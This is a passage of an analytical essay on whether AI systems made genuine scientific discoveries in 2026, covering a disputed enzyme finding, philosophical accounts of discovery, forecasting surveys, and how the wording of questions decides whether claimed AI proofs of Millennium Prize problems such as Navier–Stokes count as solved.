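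These statements are compatible, apart from Mestre's suspicion about the training data. His group could have found the pattern first, and Claude could have found it independently. Anthropic's result would then be a rediscovery, but still good evidence of ability, because specialists had considered the system worth years of study. If Mestre's drafts influenced Claude, the result would be much weaker evidence that AI can find such patterns by itself.

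Researchers could give the same prompts to another company's model that was trained before the announcement. If it found the pattern, a leak of Mestre's work wouldn't be needed to explain Claude's success. A failure wouldn't prove a leak, because the model might just be worse at biology. An independent auditor could also search Claude's training data for distinctive sentences from Mestre's drafts.

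The dispute was still unresolved in October 2026. According to NDTV, there was no established evidence that Anthropic had used Mestre's work, and Anthropic's research hadn't appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. Mestre was winding down his projects with Claude and moving to other models.

### Whether AI can discover anything

Some philosophers would deny Claude credit even if nobody had studied ART before. They argue that discovery requires understanding and that AI systems don't understand, so they can't discover anything. The argument is valid, but both premises are open to challenge.

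Duede and Friedman, in *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*, reject the first premise, but they begin with an example that makes it plausible. In 1974, Chinese farmers digging a well found broken pieces of the Terracotta Army, which archaeologists later identified. Most people would say the farmers found something but didn't make a scientific discovery. By contrast, the palaeontologists who found Tiktaalik, a fossil intermediate between fish and land animals, had used their knowledge of evolution and geology to decide where to look.

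The difference seems to be that the palaeontologists understood what they were doing. Duede and Friedman divide this understanding into competence in the field, awareness of the limits of that competence, and broad knowledge of the subject. They conclude that a discoverer doesn't need it, and their example is the discovery of the pulsar. In 1967 Jocelyn Bell Burnell, a second-year doctoral student, noticed an odd, regular signal in the output of a new radio telescope. She called it "scruff" and couldn't explain it. Her supervisor, Antony Hewish, and others worked out that it came from a new kind of star, now called a pulsar. Almost everyone agrees that Bell Burnell discovered it.

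The counterexample works against the demanding premise that a discoverer must be able to explain the finding, but it is less convincing against a weaker version. Bell Burnell knew what the recorder normally produced, recognised that this signal was different and kept investigating, which took some competence. She also knew that she couldn't explain the signal, which was a kind of awareness of her limits. Duede and Friedman reply that a suitably programmed AI could also gather more data when it found something unusual, without any capacity for reflection. If so, AI may already meet the weaker requirement.

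Whether the second premise is true depends on what understanding means. In *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, Krenn and Champion (2026) imagine an oracle that correctly predicts the result of every experiment. It would transform science, but scientists would still want to know how it arrived at its predictions. An AI system could likewise make accurate predictions without giving anyone insight.

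Krenn and Champion draw on a definition of understanding by the philosopher Henk de Regt. Roughly, scientists understand a phenomenon if they have a theory whose typical consequences they can recognise without exact calculations. A physicist who sees immediately that a heavier pendulum bob won't change the timing of the swing understands something about pendulums. The definition doesn't require a human, so a machine could satisfy it. But it is hard to say what "without exact calculations" means for a program that does nothing but calculate. Krenn and Champion instead use a test of whether the system can teach what it has found, but they admit this test can't be used on a large scale.

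The claim that AI lacks understanding is therefore unproven, and there is no agreed way to prove it. Anyone who accepts the first premise should conclude only that we don't know whether AI can make discoveries. Duede and Friedman make a similar point about competence. We can't tell whether the reasons a language model gives for an answer are the ones that produced it, but human scientists often can't say how they arrived at their ideas either.

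In Duede and Friedman's own account, a discovery either reveals a gap in knowledge or bridges one. Bell Burnell revealed a gap when she detected a signal nobody could explain, while the palaeontologists who found Tiktaalik bridged one, since biologists already knew that such an animal was missing from the fossil record. Duede and Friedman also count AI's breakthrough in predicting how proteins fold as bridging a gap. They conclude that AI systems can make discoveries, though they don't think this makes the systems scientists or candidates for prizes.

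Their account fits the Erdős solutions well, since each one bridged a gap that mathematicians had already identified. Claude's enzyme finding, if it was original, would have revealed a gap, because nobody knows what the repeating pattern does. But the dispute with Mestre shows that the account is ambiguous about whose knowledge has the gap. The pattern was missing from the published literature in September 2026, but the Copenhagen group says it already knew of the pattern. On this account, Anthropic's claim to a discovery depends on whether unpublished knowledge counts.

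An account of discovery also shouldn't give credit just for recording data. The telescope's chart recorder registered the pulsar before Bell Burnell saw it, but nobody credits the recorder with a discovery, because it recorded everything without picking anything out. The agent that noticed the repeats did something closer to what Bell Burnell did, at least if its prompt didn't specify what to look for.

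MIT Technology Review Japan reports that AI companies present their systems as discoverers rather than as tools like microscopes. Critics think this misrepresents science, where new knowledge comes from collaboration and a growing set of tools, not from a single agent. The ART finding depended on people who collected DNA from oceans and soil, earlier research on the enzyme, the engineers who built Claude and the scientists who ran the experiments.

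The collective view is a fair description of how science works, but it applies to people as well. Bell Burnell also depended on a telescope, a supervisor and earlier astronomy. Anyone who denies Claude credit on these grounds should also give less credit to individual human scientists. The collective view is therefore a reason to be careful about crediting anyone, but it can't show that only people can make discoveries.

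### Whether autonomy matters

A result's value mostly doesn't depend on who directed the work. If aminoadipate protects yeast from formic acid, a company that grows yeast can use that fact whether a robot or a student chose the experiment. Quanta Magazine describes a 2026 AI solution that applied a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully used on the problem before. Within a few days, related techniques had helped solve other important problems, and it made no difference that a person had posed the first one.

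A result is more useful if people can understand it, whether or not an AI found it autonomously. Krenn's group has used AI to design quantum physics experiments that no human physicist could find, but it often took the researchers weeks to work out why a design worked. The group then wrote an algorithm called Theseus, which presents its solutions as simple graphs that people can usually understand immediately. In one case, this clearer presentation let the researchers see why a design worked and extend the idea to more complex systems, and greater autonomy would not have made that design more useful.

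Autonomy matters much more if the question is whether AI can replace researchers. Suppose a field has H hours of human labour and a computing budget of C. If each AI result needs h hours of human direction and costs c in computing, then

AI results = the smaller of H/h and C/c

In a field of 1,000 researchers who each work 2,000 hours a year, H is 2 million hours. Suppose each result needs 100 hours of direction and costs $10,000 in computing, about what Astra's official run cost per solved problem. With a computing budget of $50 million, the field can afford 5,000 results, though its researchers have time to direct 20,000. Full autonomy would free 500,000 researcher hours but wouldn't increase the number of AI results.

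If the cost falls to $100 per result, the same budget pays for 500,000 results, but people can still direct only 20,000. Full autonomy would now increase AI's output 25-fold. Reducing the direction needed from 100 hours per result to one would have the same effect, because people could then direct 2 million results. As computing becomes cheaper, human direction can turn from a minor expense into the main limit on output, but reducing it brings most of the benefit of eliminating it.

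How easily someone else could supply the human input also matters. Almost any trained technician could move the plates in the Chalmers laboratory, so automating this step would save some wages but wouldn't make the laboratory much less dependent on scientists. Few people could have chosen Bloom's 68 problems as well as he did. A system that moves every plate but relies on an expert for its questions is further from replacing researchers than one that chooses good questions but needs a person to move the plates.

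Choosing questions is also hard to automate because nobody knows exactly what makes a question good. Krenn and his colleagues asked more than 100 leaders of research groups in Germany's Max Planck Society to rate AI-generated research ideas. They collected over 4,000 ratings but still can't explain what makes an idea interesting. Some AI systems are rewarded for taking actions whose results they can't predict, a crude form of curiosity that is enough for them to learn many computer games without seeing the score. But noise is also unpredictable, so this reward might lead a system to study a leaking reactor instead of the chemist's catalyst.

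A test of fully autonomous discovery would still need people to judge the results. Researchers could give a system an automated laboratory, a budget and a broad field such as yeast biology, but no research question. They would have to publish everything the system submitted as a finding, so that nobody could select the best results. Outside experts would then check whether each finding was sound, new and worth knowing. Their judgements wouldn't count as human direction as long as the system didn't receive them before it had finished.

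## How forecasting questions define the event

Because of differences in wording, forecasts for two questions that seem equivalent can be decades apart, and the same event can count as a yes for one and a no for the other. OpenAI's goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 has a deadline but no published resolution criteria, so people could disagree about whether OpenAI has met it.

### Every task or every occupation

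Surveys of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts show most clearly how the wording of a question can change the date they forecast. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports answers from 738 people in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023, all of whom had recently published in leading AI venues.

One question was when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another was when all occupations would be fully automatable, meaning that people could build machines to do any job better and at lower cost than human workers. Both questions were about what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it, and both excluded work where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. The table, which includes an earlier survey from 2016, gives the year in which the combined forecast reached 50%.

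| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that do every task better and more cheaply should also be able to do every occupation, or be close to being able to. The two dates should therefore be similar.

Grace and colleagues don't know why the task question gave a date of 2047 and the occupation question 2116, but they point out two differences between the questions. Only the task question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. And people who got the occupation question had first estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought of a job that is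 very hard to automate will probably give a later date. One could test this by asking about the same jobs before the task question. If people then gave a much later date than 2047, the earlier questions would explain much of the gap.

The way the survey combined answers may also have widened the gap between the two questions' dates. Grace and colleagues fitted a probability curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. Suppose six of ten people are sure the event will happen by 2050 and four are sure it will happen only in 2200. The average passes 50% by 2050. If two of the six switch to 2200, the average stays at 40% until then, and the 50% date moves by 150 years. The 2023 results look a little like this, since the answers to the two questions were only ten years apart at the 10% mark (2027 and 2037).

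Even the format of the answer affects the forecast. Half of the respondents estimated the chance that the event would happen by given years, and the other half estimated the years by which it would have a given chance of happening. For the task question in 2023, the 50% date was 34 years away in the first group and 17 years away in the second.

The surveys also included questions about research, both as individual tasks and as an occupation. A task counted as feasible if "one of the best resourced labs could implement it in less than a year". In 2023, respondents gave 33 of 39 tasks at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years. The exceptions included writing a machine-learning paper, proving publishable theorems and solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. Respondents expected AI to be able to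 replicate a machine-learning paper much sooner than write one.

The job of AI researcher was also among the distant milestones, though its forecast date moved earlier between 2016 and 2023 while the dates for the other three occupations moved later. Writing papers is only part of that job, so The AI Scientist's 2025 workshop paper might settle a loosely worded question about papers but not one about the occupation. That question would require machines to do everything an AI researcher does, and at lower cost.

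### The 2025 forecasts on AI for science

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) covers AI in science and collected forecasts in August and September 2025 from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters (people with an outstanding forecasting record) and 1,022 members of the public. The table shows four of its five questions and omits the one about electricity.

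| What the question asked | Median expert forecast | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The chance that AI will "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize problem | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 | How much help is substantial |
| The percentage of 2030 publications that are "AI-engaged", as measured by repeating an earlier study | Physics 25%, materials science 30%, medicine 30% | Whether abstracts mention AI |
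| The percentage of sales of recently approved US drugs that comes from AI-discovered drugs and products derived from them | 1.6% in 2027, 5% in 2030, 25% in 2040 | Which software counts as AI |
| The percentage of LEAP's experts who will agree, by the end of 2030, that each of seven weaknesses is a serious cognitive limitation of AI | From 20% for memory to 55% for metacognition (knowing what one doesn't know) | The opinions of the panel itself |

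The publications question shows how a measure can become unreliable as AI spreads. About 3% of papers in these fields were AI-engaged in 2022, so the experts' forecasts implied roughly a tenfold rise. But some experts gave low forecasts because they thought AI would become so ordinary that nobody would mention it in an abstract. If 90% of papers used AI and a third of those mentioned it in the abstract, the measured share would be 30%. A forecaster who expects nearly universal use could therefore give the same answer as one who expects AI in fewer than a third of papers.

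One respondent to the drug question asked whether older statistical methods, such as random forests, count as AI. Because the question measures sales, a single very successful drug could produce a high percentage even if AI had discovered few of the drugs on the market.

The most useful disagreement among experts was about the Millennium Prize question. A quarter of them put the chance by 2030 at 50% or more, and another quarter at 10% or less. They disagreed partly about AI itself. Optimists cited the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems. One respondent cited the Clay Institute's president, who said in June 2025 that we were "very far away from AI being able to say anything serious" about the problems.

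Forecasters were also predicting different events. Those who gave high forecasts tended to count any meaningful acceleration of joint work by people and AI. Those who gave low forecasts read the question more strictly, and one noted that the criteria required a contribution "likely not producible without AI". Many also cited the Clay Institute's rule that it must wait two years after publication to award a prize, which they thought almost ruled out the 2027 and 2030 dates. That conclusion holds only if the question requires the prize to have been awarded by those dates.

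### What OpenAI claimed about Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air flow. The Millennium Prize problem is, roughly, to determine whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth or can "blow up", for instance by reaching unlimited speed in a finite time.

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced "a solution" to this problem from an internal system, with a written proof and a formal version in Lean. *Self-similar swirl*, a September paper that compares an older exact solution with OpenAI's construction, sets out the theorem precisely. According to *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* (2026), OpenAI claims that for every viscosity ν > 0 there is a smooth force, acting only in a limited region and for a limited time, and a flow u that is smooth until time 1, with

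u = 0 at time 0

total energy bounded at all times before 1

maximum speed unbounded as time approaches 1

The fluid starts at rest, the force stirs it, and the speed at some point grows without limit even though the total energy stays bounded.

The force makes the word "solve" difficult to apply. Solving the official problem requires proving any one of four statements. Two say that a fluid with no outside force always stays smooth, in open space or in a repeating pattern. The other two say that a fluid can break down, and they allow a smooth force. OpenAI's theorem addresses the second pair and leaves the first pair open. But *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* notes that most people who talk about the Navier–Stokes problem mean the version without a force. The same proof would therefore lead to different answers for a question worded "solve the Millennium Prize problem" and one worded "show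 whether an unforced fluid can blow up."

### What has been verified

Lean accepted the formal proof, which is strong evidence that the theorem is true, as long as the formal statement matches the problem. It is weaker evidence that the 166-page written proof is correct. In October, *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) showed that the formal and written proofs differ.

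The first example is at school level and uses the polynomial p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1, which is never negative when x is at least −1. GPT-6 Astra was given a false proof of this fact, which wrongly factorised p as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 that product is −1, but p(0) = 1. When asked for the same argument in Lean, Astra returned a valid proof that used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Anyone who saw only that Lean had accepted the translation might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

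The Lean proof for Navier–Stokes also differs from the written one. At one step, the written proof bounds the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest result in the Lean code needs m + 5, so it is weaker. It was evidently good enough for the Lean proof, but it doesn't establish the bound in the paper. At another step, which limits the effect of pressure, both the bound and the argument for it are different.

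Bastounis and colleagues say the written proof needs the same peer review as any other, though they don't claim it is wrong. They also argue that no program can guarantee a faithful translation, because resolving the ambiguities in ordinary mathematical prose is harder than the halting problem, a standard example of a problem no program can solve in every case.

Hansen thinks the mismatch is unlikely to be fatal. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports his view that the Lean code contains a solution, but not the one in the paper. OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

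Other mathematicians have built on the work without settling whether it is correct. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* found in September that the first two follow-up papers used the construction without checking it. In November, *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (2026) continued a two-part treatment of the same kind of blow-up and cited OpenAI's manuscript. If it contains a separate correct proof, the theorem would hold even if OpenAI's written version had a gap. Its acknowledgements mention AI tools only for preparing and polishing the article.

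The Clay Mathematics Institute has become slightly more careful in its language. Its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026), published on 11 September, said the problem "has apparently been settled". Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), published on 4 December, referred to "the claims" that the problem had been settled, and said the principles behind the prize rules remained valid.

Infobae's *Instituto Clay valorará si la solución al problema de Navier-Stokes depende* (2026) explains that the Clay Institute considers a prize only after a solution has appeared in a qualifying publication, at least two years have passed, and mathematicians have generally accepted it. If a journal published the proof in March 2027, the institute couldn't consider a prize before March 2029. OpenAI has also said it won't claim the prize. A forecasting question that requires the award could therefore resolve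 "no" in 2030 even if every mathematician had accepted the proof by then.

### "Solve", "assist" and "solve autonomously"

Based on the Lean proof and Hansen's reading of it, AI has probably solved the forced version of Navier–Stokes as the official problem statement defines it. A cautious judge would still wait for a completed expert review.

"Substantially assist" is easier to satisfy if it means that AI contributed a great deal, because OpenAI's system produced the whole proof. Whether the proof qualifies is less clear if AI must have contributed something that people probably couldn't have done without it. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already developed a method for producing blow-up with a rough force. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, extended it to smooth forces for two related systems of equations and posted their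 proofs the day before OpenAI's announcement. They might soon have solved the Navier–Stokes case too, but they had worked with Claude and OpenAI's Codex for about a year, so their success wouldn't show that people could have done it without AI.

The Navier–Stokes result meets the "autonomously" criterion least well. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) describes 10,000 autonomous agents directed by OpenAI's mathematicians. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that OpenAI started on 1 September, after hearing rumours that Alpöge and Buckmaster had solved a related problem. Nearly 100 agents first spent about 50 hours on the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, and OpenAI then put about 10,000 agents on Navier–Stokes. People therefore chose the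 problem, picked an easier one to begin with and decided when to scale up. They may also have thought it was a good time to try because they had heard that rivals had made progress.

Buckmaster says OpenAI's run began after the company heard of his progress, while OpenAI says its investigation ruled out any influence from his Codex prompts. If evidence emerged that his ideas had reached the agents, the result would look even less independent, but this wouldn't affect whether the theorem was true.

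Forecasters had long treated the autonomous version as harder. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) also requires publication in a peer-reviewed mathematics journal. In January 2025 its median forecast was December 2033, from only 14 forecasters, and by November it had moved to June 2035. That month, forecasters on a looser Metaculus question by the user isinlor (2020) gave a 38% chance that AI would solve the next Millennium Prize problem. The two forecasts can't be compared directly, since one is a date and the other a probability, but someone could consistently believe both.

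Three more Millennium Prize claims followed in the autumn. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that on 10 November a committee of five physicists, convened by OpenAI, accepted an AI proof of the first half of the Yang–Mills problem, which asks whether a theory behind much of particle physics is mathematically sound. The second half, the "mass gap", remains open. The proof extends the methods of a mathematician named Balaban. Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem statement, said that "if there had been ten Balabans, this would have been done by the 1990s". If he's right, people could have done what the AI did.

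On 20 November, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the best-known open problem in mathematics. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) reports that he chose the approach and quotes him as saying that Claude then "far outpaced me". The same day, Alpöge and Buckmaster posted a paper claiming that a fluid governed by the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up with no outside force. Nobody outside the two teams had yet reported checking that the statement proved in Lean matched the real problem in either case. The Navier–Stokes proof also depended on a numerical certificate that the team hadn't released.

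The table shows how each claim would fare under three wordings, on the evidence available in early December 2026.

| Claim | "AI solves" | "AI solves or substantially assists in solving" | "AI, operating independently", with journal publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes with a force (OpenAI) | Probably yes on the official statement; no if the question means an unforced fluid | Probably yes | No: people directed the run, and OpenAI released the proof itself |
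| First half of Yang–Mills (OpenAI) | No: the mass gap is open | Arguable: AI helped, but nobody has solved the problem | No |
| Riemann hypothesis (Alpöge and Claude) | Arguable, because a person chose the approach | Yes, if the proof stands | No |
| Navier–Stokes without a force (Alpöge and Buckmaster) | No: AI helped its human authors | Yes, if the proof stands and AI's help was substantial | No |

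The judge's verdict also determines how accurate the 2025 forecasts look. A common measure of accuracy, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0, so lower is better. The median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027, which scores 0.81 if the judge says yes and 0.01 if the judge says no. It could be among the worst or the best forecasts in the survey, depending on how the judge interprets "substantially assist".

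### A threefold acceleration

The meaning of a question about speed-up also depends on what it measures. In a 2025 pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters about a threefold acceleration of AI progress. The survey defined this as a two-year period before 2029 in which "effective compute" grows by at least as large a factor as it did in the six years from the start of 2018. Effective compute combines the computing power used to train models with improvements in algorithms. If a new model uses twice the computing power and its algorithms need half as much for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold.

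To meet this threefold threshold, AI would have to do much more than triple the pace of algorithmic research, unless computing power also grew faster. Suppose computing power grows 4-fold a year and algorithms improve 3-fold, so that effective compute grows 12-fold a year, or about 3 million-fold over six years. To match that in two years, effective compute would have to grow 1,728-fold a year. If computing power still grew only 4-fold, algorithms would have to improve 432-fold a year, which is about 5.5 times the old pace on a logarithmic scale.

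The question also doesn't specify a cause, so a sudden surge in spending on chips could in principle satisfy it without any help from AI. Anthropic's own test for a doubling, by contrast, requires that AI be responsible. Both groups thought a large acceleration in physical computing power was unlikely, so this difference matters less in practice.

The experts gave the event a median chance of 20%, and the superforecasters 8%. When METR asked them to suppose that tests showed AI doing better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians became 20.5% and 18%. This suggests that much of the disagreement was about whether AI would reach that level, although with so few people, one or two could shift a median noticeably. The experts' median hardly moved, perhaps because they already expected AI to reach it. Evidence that AI had beaten people on RE-Bench, a set of day-long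 research engineering tasks, would have changed few minds in either group, since many expected that to happen by 2027. But if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, METR's experts thought the acceleration would be more likely than not.

Benchmark scores are convenient for resolving forecasting questions because anyone can look them up. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a question about the hardest problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. A model reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The benchmark's problems change over time, but the question is resolved by the best score so far, so one easy set can raise the answer permanently. A reader commented that the set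 behind the 33% score had only 15 problems, of which the model had solved five. Each problem was therefore worth almost seven percentage points.

### The prediction of an end-to-end discovery

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, makes predictions each year and grades them the next. In 2024 it predicted that a major machine-learning conference or workshop would accept a paper generated by an AI scientist, and it later graded the prediction correct. The prediction would have failed without the words "or workshop", because The AI Scientist's paper had passed review only at a workshop.

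The 2025 prediction was more demanding: "Open-ended agents make a meaningful scientific discovery end-to-end (hypothesis, experiment, paper)." The State of AI Report is due to grade it in the October 2026 edition, and its *Can AI Agents Make Scientific Discoveries?* sets out the criteria. AI must drive the work from hypothesis to paper. People may choose the broad field and provide physical access, but they "cannot quietly supply the central idea". The best evidence would be independent reproduction, expert validation or acceptance by a serious venue that knows about the AI's role.

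The report's example of a near miss is AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that found a faster way to multiply certain 4 × 4 matrices. A computer can check the result, and it improves on a method from 1969, but people chose the problem, wrote the program that scored the attempts and decided that the result mattered.

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof doesn't meet that standard, however important it is, because people chose the question. The yeast laboratory at Chalmers comes closer, but its best-known finding still needs independent replication. Claude's enzyme finding may best meet the requirement for the hypothesis, because it started from a broad request, but the dispute over who found the system first counts against it. A strict judge should have marked the prediction as a miss in October 2026. A more lenient judge could have counted the enzyme finding, because the criteria allow people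 to provide physical access, as Anthropic's biologists did, and don't say whether an unpublished earlier finding disqualifies a discovery.

### Five sample questions

The table gives one original example question for each definition; none comes from a forecasting site. The deadline is for the verdict, which must come after the research because checking takes time. The last column gives the most likely way for the answer to be "yes" while the claim people care about is false.

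| Definition | Threshold for "yes" | Data source | Judge | Deadline | Likeliest misleading "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of output | AI produced the main argument in over half of the sound, new results in mathematics papers posted in 2028 | A random sample of 400 papers | Three referees per paper, using Lean where possible | End of 2029 | AI floods the field with correct but minor theorems that nobody uses |
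| Share of work | AI leads (AL4 or above) at least half of the AI R&D at two leading companies, weighted by the hours a person would need | 400 randomly chosen pieces of work from each company, from early 2028 | The same independent raters at both | End of 2028 | Agents do a lot of extra work that nobody would have thought worth doing by hand |
| Speed-up | Teams with the newest AI produce sound results at least twice as fast as teams limited to models more than a year old | A randomised trial with staggered starts and at least 100 projects | A panel that doesn't know which teams had the newest AI | End of 2028 | Teams still waiting for the new model put off their hardest work until they get it |
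| Parity | AI papers average no more than half a point below those of randomly sampled NLP researchers, on a ten-point scale and with equal budgets | At least 63 new projects on each side | Specialists who don't know who wrote each paper | End of 2028 | The strongest researchers decline to take part |
| Autonomous discovery | Given only a broad field and an automated laboratory, AI submits 20 findings, of which at least ten are new, worth publishing and replicated elsewhere | Every finding the system submits, with its complete logs | Outside experts and two independent laboratories | End of 2030 | The people who stocked the laboratory had already narrowed the choice to promising questions |
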